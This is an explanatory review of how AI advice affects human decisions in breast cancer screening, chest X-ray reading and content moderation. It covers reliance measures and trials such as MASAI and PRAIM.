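# Human-AI collaboration in medical diagnosis and content moderation: when AI suggestions help and when they degrade human performance

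## How AI advice enters a human decision, and how its effect is measured

In human-AI collaboration, an AI system produces an output about a case, and a person makes or confirms the decision with that output in view. For example, a radiologist screening for breast cancer sees nothing suspicious in a woman's X-rays, but the software has marked a small region. Calling the woman back would most likely mean tests she does not need, but ignoring the mark could mean missing a cancer. A content moderator has a similar problem when the software scores a post as 92% likely to be hate speech, but it looks to him like somebody quoting abuse to complain about it.

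In both diagnosis and moderation, the question is whether a person decides better with the AI output than without it, and whether the two together decide better than the software alone. Neither can be assumed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

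AI advice is any AI output that reaches the reviewer, the person who makes the decision, whether it is a label, a probability, a mark on an image or a written suggestion. A human in the loop is someone who must make or confirm a decision that an AI system has informed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) includes the power to override the AI's recommendation in its definition.

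### Where the advice enters

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer sees the AI's advice before or while judging the case. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls this software a concurrent reader, and calls software that switches on only after the radiologist has read the scan a second reader. For finding nodules on chest CT, the guide cites several studies in which concurrent use was faster and slightly less accurate, though the evidence is limited and the results vary.

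In screening programmes where two radiologists read every examination, "second reader" can also mean software that replaces one of them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review from January 2026, found that this was the most common design among the studies it reviewed, with a human specialist settling disagreements between the software and the radiologist. The software can also be used later in the process. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which the two radiologists and the third who settled their disagreements could not see the AI opinion. A panel of senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked, only if the radiologists had decided against recalling a woman whom the software flagged.

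A silent check runs in the background and interrupts only when the reviewer appears to have made a mistake. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which used a silent check called the "safety net". The radiologist reads the examination without help. If she calls it unsuspicious and the AI model has rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and she must accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women in the study's AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer.

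*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built to check general medical care in the background. Each time a clinician leaves an important field of the electronic record, the tool sends the clinician's notes to a large language model. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks an alert the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician has read and acknowledged it. An earlier version ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The automatic version covers every visit, but it depends heavily on the threshold the designers set for a red alert, because in testing, too many alerts risked leading clinicians to ignore them.

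Triage uses an AI score to decide which cases get more, less or no human attention. In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for untagged examinations and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. Moderation queues also use triage. Meta, for example, ranks posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules.

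Triage becomes deferral when the AI system decides the clear cases alone and passes the rest to a person, so that some cases get no human review. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described such a rule, under which software could remove a post it rated as nearly certain to be a violation and send less certain cases to review teams. In breast screening, researchers have tested rules that clear between 20% and 70% of examinations without a radiologist, and some that also automatically recall the women with the highest AI scores. Organisations choose the threshold for deferral, and it changes over time. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company reserves the most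 nuanced, complex and high-stakes decisions for people. Deferral also affects measurement, because a moderator whose easy cases have gone to the software will have a lower accuracy than before, even if their skill has not changed.

### Measuring accuracy when most cases are negative

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that a test or reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of real negatives that it correctly clears. Someone looking at an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are right. This value depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that really are positive.

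Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. Software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 54 of the 60, but it also flags 497 of the 9,940 women without cancer. Of the 551 women flagged, 54 have cancer, a positive predictive value of just under 10%. If 3,000 of the 10,000 had cancer, 89% of the same software's alarms would be correct. A radiologist who has learned from experience that most marks are false is therefore right, but that experience may also lead her to dismiss a mark on a real cancer.

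Figures from real screening are similar. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.2 per 1,000, so about 15% of recalled women had cancer. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when so few women have the disease. In the invented example, a rule that cleared every woman would be 99.4% accurate but would find no cancers.

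In content moderation, the volume alone causes trouble. When the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, began examining the company's special treatment of prominent users in 2021, Meta said it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean a million mistakes a day. Platforms also define "prevalence" in their own way. Facebook (2019) uses it to measure how much violating material people actually see, so a post that nobody views barely counts.

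Some systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% are positive. A system can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Calibration matters a lot for deferral, because "nearly certain" ratings need to be almost always right before people let software act on them alone.

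All these measures need a reference standard, the label against which researchers score a decision, such as a biopsy result, the view of an expert panel or a ruling by a platform's policy team. The choice of standard changes the results. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, reported a cancer prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% where researchers counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% where they also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Under the narrower standard, a woman whose cancer everybody missed at screening counts as healthy, so if the software flags her, researchers score it as a false alarm.

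### Augmentation, synergy and the two ways to rely badly

Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which two tasks show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate. In classifying bird photographs, there was synergy, as people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

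Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting advice that is right. Both usually occur in the same person on the same day, for reasons that range from habit to overconfidence. A simple piece of accounting connects them to the final result. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *a* the share of those correctly advised cases that the reviewer gets right, and *r* the share of wrongly advised cases that the reviewer gets right all the same. Then:

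team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same identity as correct adherence plus correct overrides. When a decision has two options, 1 − a is the under-reliance rate and 1 − r is the over-reliance rate. In an illustrative example, the AI is right in 85% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, is right in 80%.

| a | r | From correct advice (0.85 × a) | From wrong advice (0.15 × r) | Team accuracy | Result |
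|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 80.75% | 6.00% | 86.75% | Synergy |
| 0.93 | 0.25 | 79.05% | 3.75% | 82.80% | Augmentation only |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 76.50% | 3.00% | 79.50% | Harm |

The reviewer in the bottom row accepts nine out of ten pieces of good advice and still does slightly worse than with no advice. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she would get 80% right unaided, both on the cases where the AI is right and on those where it is wrong. Good advice raises her accuracy from 80% to 90% on 85% of the cases, a gain of 8.5 points overall. Bad advice lowers it from 80% to 20% on the other 15%, a loss of 9 points.

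When an AI is more accurate than the reviewer, synergy requires her to catch more wrong recommendations than the number of correct ones she rejects. This means (1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a), where p is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of wrong recommendations she catches, and a is the share of correct ones she accepts. If she rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, she must catch more than 28% of the wrong ones from an 85% accurate AI, and more than 95% of them from a 95% accurate AI. A more accurate AI therefore leaves her less room to improve accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a reviewer who follows less than 2p − 100% of all recommendations, or 70% for an 85% accurate AI, must do worse than the AI alone, however good her judgement.

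For rare conditions, it is better to apply the identity separately to the actual positives and the actual negatives. This gives the team's sensitivity and specificity, respectively, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI does not show how well she uses its advice. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right on seven of ten cases and the person follows it on seven of ten. Depending on which seven, the person gets 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the cases right. Team accuracy is also an incomplete measure because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same gain can come from accepting good advice more often or from telling good advice from bad. For example, a reviewer who follows an 85% accurate AI on nine cases in ten, chosen at random, is right 78% of the time. If a redesigned screen persuades her to follow it every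 time, her accuracy rises to 85%, even though she is no better at spotting the AI's errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, which separates the loss due to how often they accept advice from the loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad.

Published rates of over-reliance may not be comparable because researchers count it differently. The simple method counts every case where a person accepted wrong advice, which, as *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) notes, includes cases where the person was already wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person had the right answer and gave it up. This stricter count isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires a record of the person's answer before they saw the advice.

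### What a comparison can show

To see which decisions the advice changed, researchers can ask for a judgement, show the advice, then ask again. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that people may cling to their first answer, and that in much real work nobody makes an unaided judgement first. Researchers can instead compare reviewers who have the advice with reviewers who do not. This measures augmentation directly but gives less information about which decisions the advice changed.

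A study that doesn't measure the AI's performance alone cannot show synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Comparing the AI alone with the person alone shows neither synergy nor augmentation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, found a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader, with 39 months of follow-up to catch later cancers. This is good evidence about the software, but it doesn't show how a radiologist would use the software's marks.

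Test cases let researchers control when the AI is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a lending experiment in which 121 online participants each reviewed twelve loan applications. The researchers made sure that the AI was wrong on exactly four, so they could count every time a participant accepted bad advice. But the participants needed no experience of lending, and their decisions didn't affect anyone's loan.

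Studies of live work involve real stakes, but their results are harder to interpret. Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and the software had tagged more of the examinations they read with it as normal (59.4%, against 53.3% in the comparison group). Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for this difference to make the groups comparable. The software may also behave differently in live use. When the British study moved from stored mammograms to a live trial at 12 sites, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the alarm threshold needed resetting.

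Better clinical decisions may not improve patients' health. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, had independent physicians rate records of patient visits to Penda's clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Expert raters again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit to patients, though a modest one remains possible.

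## Breast cancer screening: from early detection software to the MASAI trial

Studies of AI advice in breast screening have covered hundreds of thousands of women, and their results can look contradictory. Many radiologists repeat a wrong rating when experimenters show them one, but radiologists find more cancers when whole screening programmes adopt AI software.

### Double reading and the cancers it misses

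European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram so that the second can catch what the first overlooks. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reported a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader alone and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration, in a Danish cohort of about 258,000 mammograms.

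Countries organise double reading differently. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a case goes to a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see what the first concluded. Both systems require two readings of every examination. Nearly all of the examinations are from healthy women, and many countries are short of radiologists.

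Even with two readers, screening misses some cancers. Cancers diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, are called interval cancers. Some were not visible on the earlier mammogram, but Lång and colleagues report that 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when radiologists look at it again. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their rate is an important test of a programme. The number of cancers found at screening is quicker to measure but harder to interpret, because it includes overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused the woman problems.

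### The first detection software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that the United States approved CAD, adopted it at scale and reimbursed clinics for using it. Years later, studies covering hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that everybody had assumed.

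A large American study by Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening before and after clinics introduced CAD. As Lång and colleagues summarise it, detection of in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, rose 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.09). Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found that CAD increased false positives and the resulting costs. Lång and colleagues conclude that using CAD in screening could not be justified.

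CAD is a warning against buying software, as clinics did, before anyone has measured what radiologists do with its marks in ordinary practice. Newer systems use deep learning and are considerably more accurate, but they show radiologists their marks in much the same way.

### Reading mammograms with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It suggested a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

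| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct across all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), resisted wrong suggestions best but still got fewer than half of those cases right. The last column weights the two results by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion from the supposed AI would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than that.

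There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to a clinic. The study compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with ones that had wrong suggestions, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. A reading was also counted as correct only if it matched the exact category, though some wrong categories would change nothing for the patient. For example, women in BI-RADS 1 and 2 both return to routine screening. Finally, the researchers chose which mammograms got wrong suggestions. A real system tends to fail on difficult images, which radiologists may have struggled with anyway, while a planted error can appear on an image they would have read correctly without help.

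Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used the mistakes of a real commercial system instead. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases six weeks later with the software's marks. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and had marked the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

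False marks did not mislead the readers in the same way. Among healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. The software placed three marks on her images, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers picked out a false-positive region without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

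Everyone read without AI first, so another possible explanation is that readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round for some other reason. They would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The experiment is good evidence that the absence of a mark can be dangerous, but ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few to estimate reliably how often it is.

Other reader studies have produced results more favorable to the software. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports one in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it. The researchers treated these figures as comparable, and reading times hardly differed.

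### How MASAI combined triage and marks

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a complete screening workflow in the Swedish national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 opted out. After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew the assignment.

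The radiologists knew which group they were reading for. Sixteen of them read for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read. This kept them from choosing their cases, but knowing the group could still have affected how they read.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For examinations that scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious regions and scored each one. The table shows the results for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, from the interim safety analysis by Lång and colleagues.

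| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, in the worklist and beside the images, but the marks stayed hidden until they had read the examination and switched the marks on. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could also refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

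Lång and colleagues write that they showed the score so early to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among the examinations she is reading should be less likely to recall a healthy woman, and one who knows that it is common should be less likely to dismiss a faint abnormality. MASAI made use of an influence that many designers try to prevent by hiding AI output.

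In the full trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women to whom the software gave the highest scores, despite the instruction. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, take this as evidence that radiologists must retain the final decision to keep false positives low.

### What MASAI found

After 19 exclusions, the analysis covered 105,915 women. The results on detection and workload came first.

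| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) than those without it, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The trial did not time the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at an assumed 50 examinations an hour, the reduction in the interim analysis alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

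The type of cancer matters as much as the number, since CAD had mainly found more in situ disease. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that none of the extra in situ cancers were of the lowest grade. These findings are reassuring about overdiagnosis but do not rule it out, because 33 of the extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

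The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested for non-inferiority, with interval cancers as the primary outcome. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable, given the work it saved, if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%.

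In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its target. But the interval includes 1, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The trial therefore did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, although the observed rate was 12% lower (p = 0.41). Interval cancers are so rare that, by the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a difference as small as the one MASAI observed.

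Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 versus 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced in stage (38 versus 48). They present these counts descriptively, and the numbers are too small to support strong conclusions.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which gives sensitivities of 338 out of 420 (80.5%) and 262 out of 355 (73.8%). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

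Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same amount of cancer, yet screening found about 65 more cases in the AI group. Chance may account for some of them. The rest would otherwise have been found later, probably at the next screening round, or never. If AI-supported reading mostly brings diagnosis forward, the next round should find fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, in the AI group. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

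MASAI also took place at a single reading centre, with one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists who recall few women by international standards. Programmes that already use one reader per examination cannot reduce their workload by dropping second readings.

### Triage, marks or both

MASAI tested several changes together. In the AI group, software sorted examinations by risk, and radiologists saw the risk score and the marks and had an instruction about the highest scores. The control group had none of these. The same totals could have resulted if the marks produced all the extra detection while single reading caused a few cancers to be missed, or if the marks did little and radiologists simply looked harder at examinations with a score of 10. A trial would need more groups to separate these effects, such as one with marks and full double reading,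 and one with triage but no marks.

Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which both readers had AI support and the number of readings stayed the same. For standard mammograms alone, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 compared with matched women from earlier years, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. In a Swedish and a Hungarian study that used AI more as an additional reader, detection rose by only 4–5%. This suggests that showing radiologists the software's findings while they read helps, but the software, populations and comparison groups also differed between the studies.

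*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI gave a cancer detection rate 1.04 times that of double reading. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised the detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review gives a pooled ratio for the three studies but advises against using it because they were designed to answer different questions.

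### PRAIM: the same idea without random assignment

The German PRAIM study was broader than MASAI, following 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, with machines from five manufacturers. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

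The results depend heavily on the adjustment. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer, and radiologists could see whether the software had tagged an examination as normal before they chose. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000, against 6.0 in the comparison group, and a clearly higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

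Eisemann and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read in either viewer, given the radiologist and how the software had tagged them. This enlarged the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. Their checks support the method. When they ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. But such checks cannot rule out every reason a radiologist might have chosen one viewer over the other, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

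PRAIM's safety net gives more direct evidence. Its alerts appeared only after the radiologist had reached an answer, so they could not influence her first reading. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204, although in a double-reading programme the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and longer follow-up is needed to learn how many of those women had cancer.

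The extra cancers in PRAIM are less reassuring than those in MASAI. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, the main kind of in situ cancer, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the increase was therefore in in situ cancer, where overdiagnosis is the greater worry. The study followed women for at least 200 days, so it has no interval cancer rate that might ease this concern. Some of its authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

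### Misled readers in a better programme

The experimental and programme results can both be right because they give different weight to the software's errors. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, AI support lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on cancers the software had missed. Those made up 35% of the cancers in the set, so the loss was about 11 points across all cancers, and readers would have needed to gain 17 points on the others to offset it. If the software had missed 20% of the cancers, the same 32-point drop would have lowered overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and a gain of 8 points on the remaining cancers would have offset it.

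Even that probably overstates the everyday loss. In the experiment, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the software missed, so relying on it could make them miss many cancers they would otherwise have found. In a real programme, the software misses some cancers that no radiologist would have seen either. The programmes also gave their radiologists more protection than the experiments did. In MASAI, radiologists looked at the images before they saw the software's marks, and two of them read each examination in the small group that contained 85% of the detected cancers.

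Some women can do worse even when the overall result improves. In MASAI, a woman whose cancer received a score of 3 had her mammogram read by one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist knew the software had rated her low-risk. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and one would expect this kind of loss if low scores made radiologists less vigilant, but the difference is well within chance.

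Better software may not remove the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had their mammograms read by a single reader.

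Researchers could use MASAI to test directly whether low scores do harm. The software did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial, but Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images for reanalysis. If researchers scored the control group's images now, they could compare how many interval cancers followed low-scoring mammograms in each group. One radiologist who knew the score read these mammograms in the AI group, while two radiologists without a score read them in the control group.

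## Chest imaging: why accurate AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays to measure how radiologists weigh an AI's predictions against their own judgment. The breast screening trials could not show this because they compared whole workflows. In the study, 227 professional radiologists received predictions from an AI model that was more accurate than most of them, but their average accuracy did not improve.

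### Four ways to read the same X-ray

The radiologists read old cases from 324 patients in Stanford University's hospital system. The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can matter a lot because X-rays are often ambiguous. A white patch in the lung, which radiologists call an airspace opacity, could be fluid, pus or blood, and it helps to know whether the patient has had a persistent cough.

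The AI predictions came from CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which used only the image. Radiologists received the model's probability for each possible finding, and studied 50 examples of its output before they began. For each finding, they used a slider to give their own probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs.

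The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 60 patient cases once each, 15 in each of the four conditions, so nobody read the same case both with and without AI. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

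Most chest findings have no definitive test, and where a test exists, doctors tend to order it only when they already suspect a problem. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case using the image and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the five specialists' probability estimates was above 50%.

### Where the advice helped and where it hurt

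Agarwal and colleagues measured how well the AI model and each radiologist ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a radiologist's probability and the model's would have scored 0.88. Combining the two could therefore improve on the AI alone, but most radiologists would have gained more from copying the AI than from the further step of combining its probability with their own.

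When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their estimates' average distance from the expert panel's answer, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, did not change significantly. Clinical history, however, reduced that distance by 4.0%. The AI predictions also slowed the radiologists by about 4%.

Radiologists' average accuracy did not improve because gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction than without it when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, and worse when it was in the middle of the range, where the prediction was uncertain. Very few cases had predictions above 80%, so the experiment shows little about how radiologists perform when the AI rates a finding as very likely to be present.

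Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the radiologist's assessment without AI. AI advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of the apparent harm might occur even without AI, because someone who gives an extreme answer on one reading will often give a less extreme one on the next. Grouping by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the evidence that uncertain AI predictions cause harm is stronger.

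The losses in accuracy are also surprising, because a radiologist who used information correctly would do no worse, on average, with more of it. She could always ignore an uninformative prediction. The losses mean that radiologists were combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears in patients with the disease divided by how often it appears in patients without it. If a kind of shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, seeing it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 3.

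To describe how people depart from this rule, Agarwal and colleagues used a model from the economist David Grether. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source of evidence then gets a weight:

log(odds with AI) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d · log(odds from the reader's own evidence)

A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI prediction too little weight relative to her own evidence. When b is larger than d, the researchers call it automation bias, a term that usually also covers failing to check the AI's output.

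A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction. She and the AI model look at the same image, so her own assessment already reflects some of what the model detects. The correct likelihood ratio measures only what the prediction adds to that assessment. Signal dependence neglect is the error of treating the prediction as separate evidence, with the likelihood ratio it would have for someone who had never seen the X-ray.

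Suppose one in five patients like this one has pneumonia, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The AI model's prediction also has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but it is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the probability should stay at 43%. If the radiologist multiplies the odds by 3 again, she counts the shadow twice and gets 9 to 4, or 69%. If she recommends treatment only above 50%, this error would lead her to recommend it for this patient.

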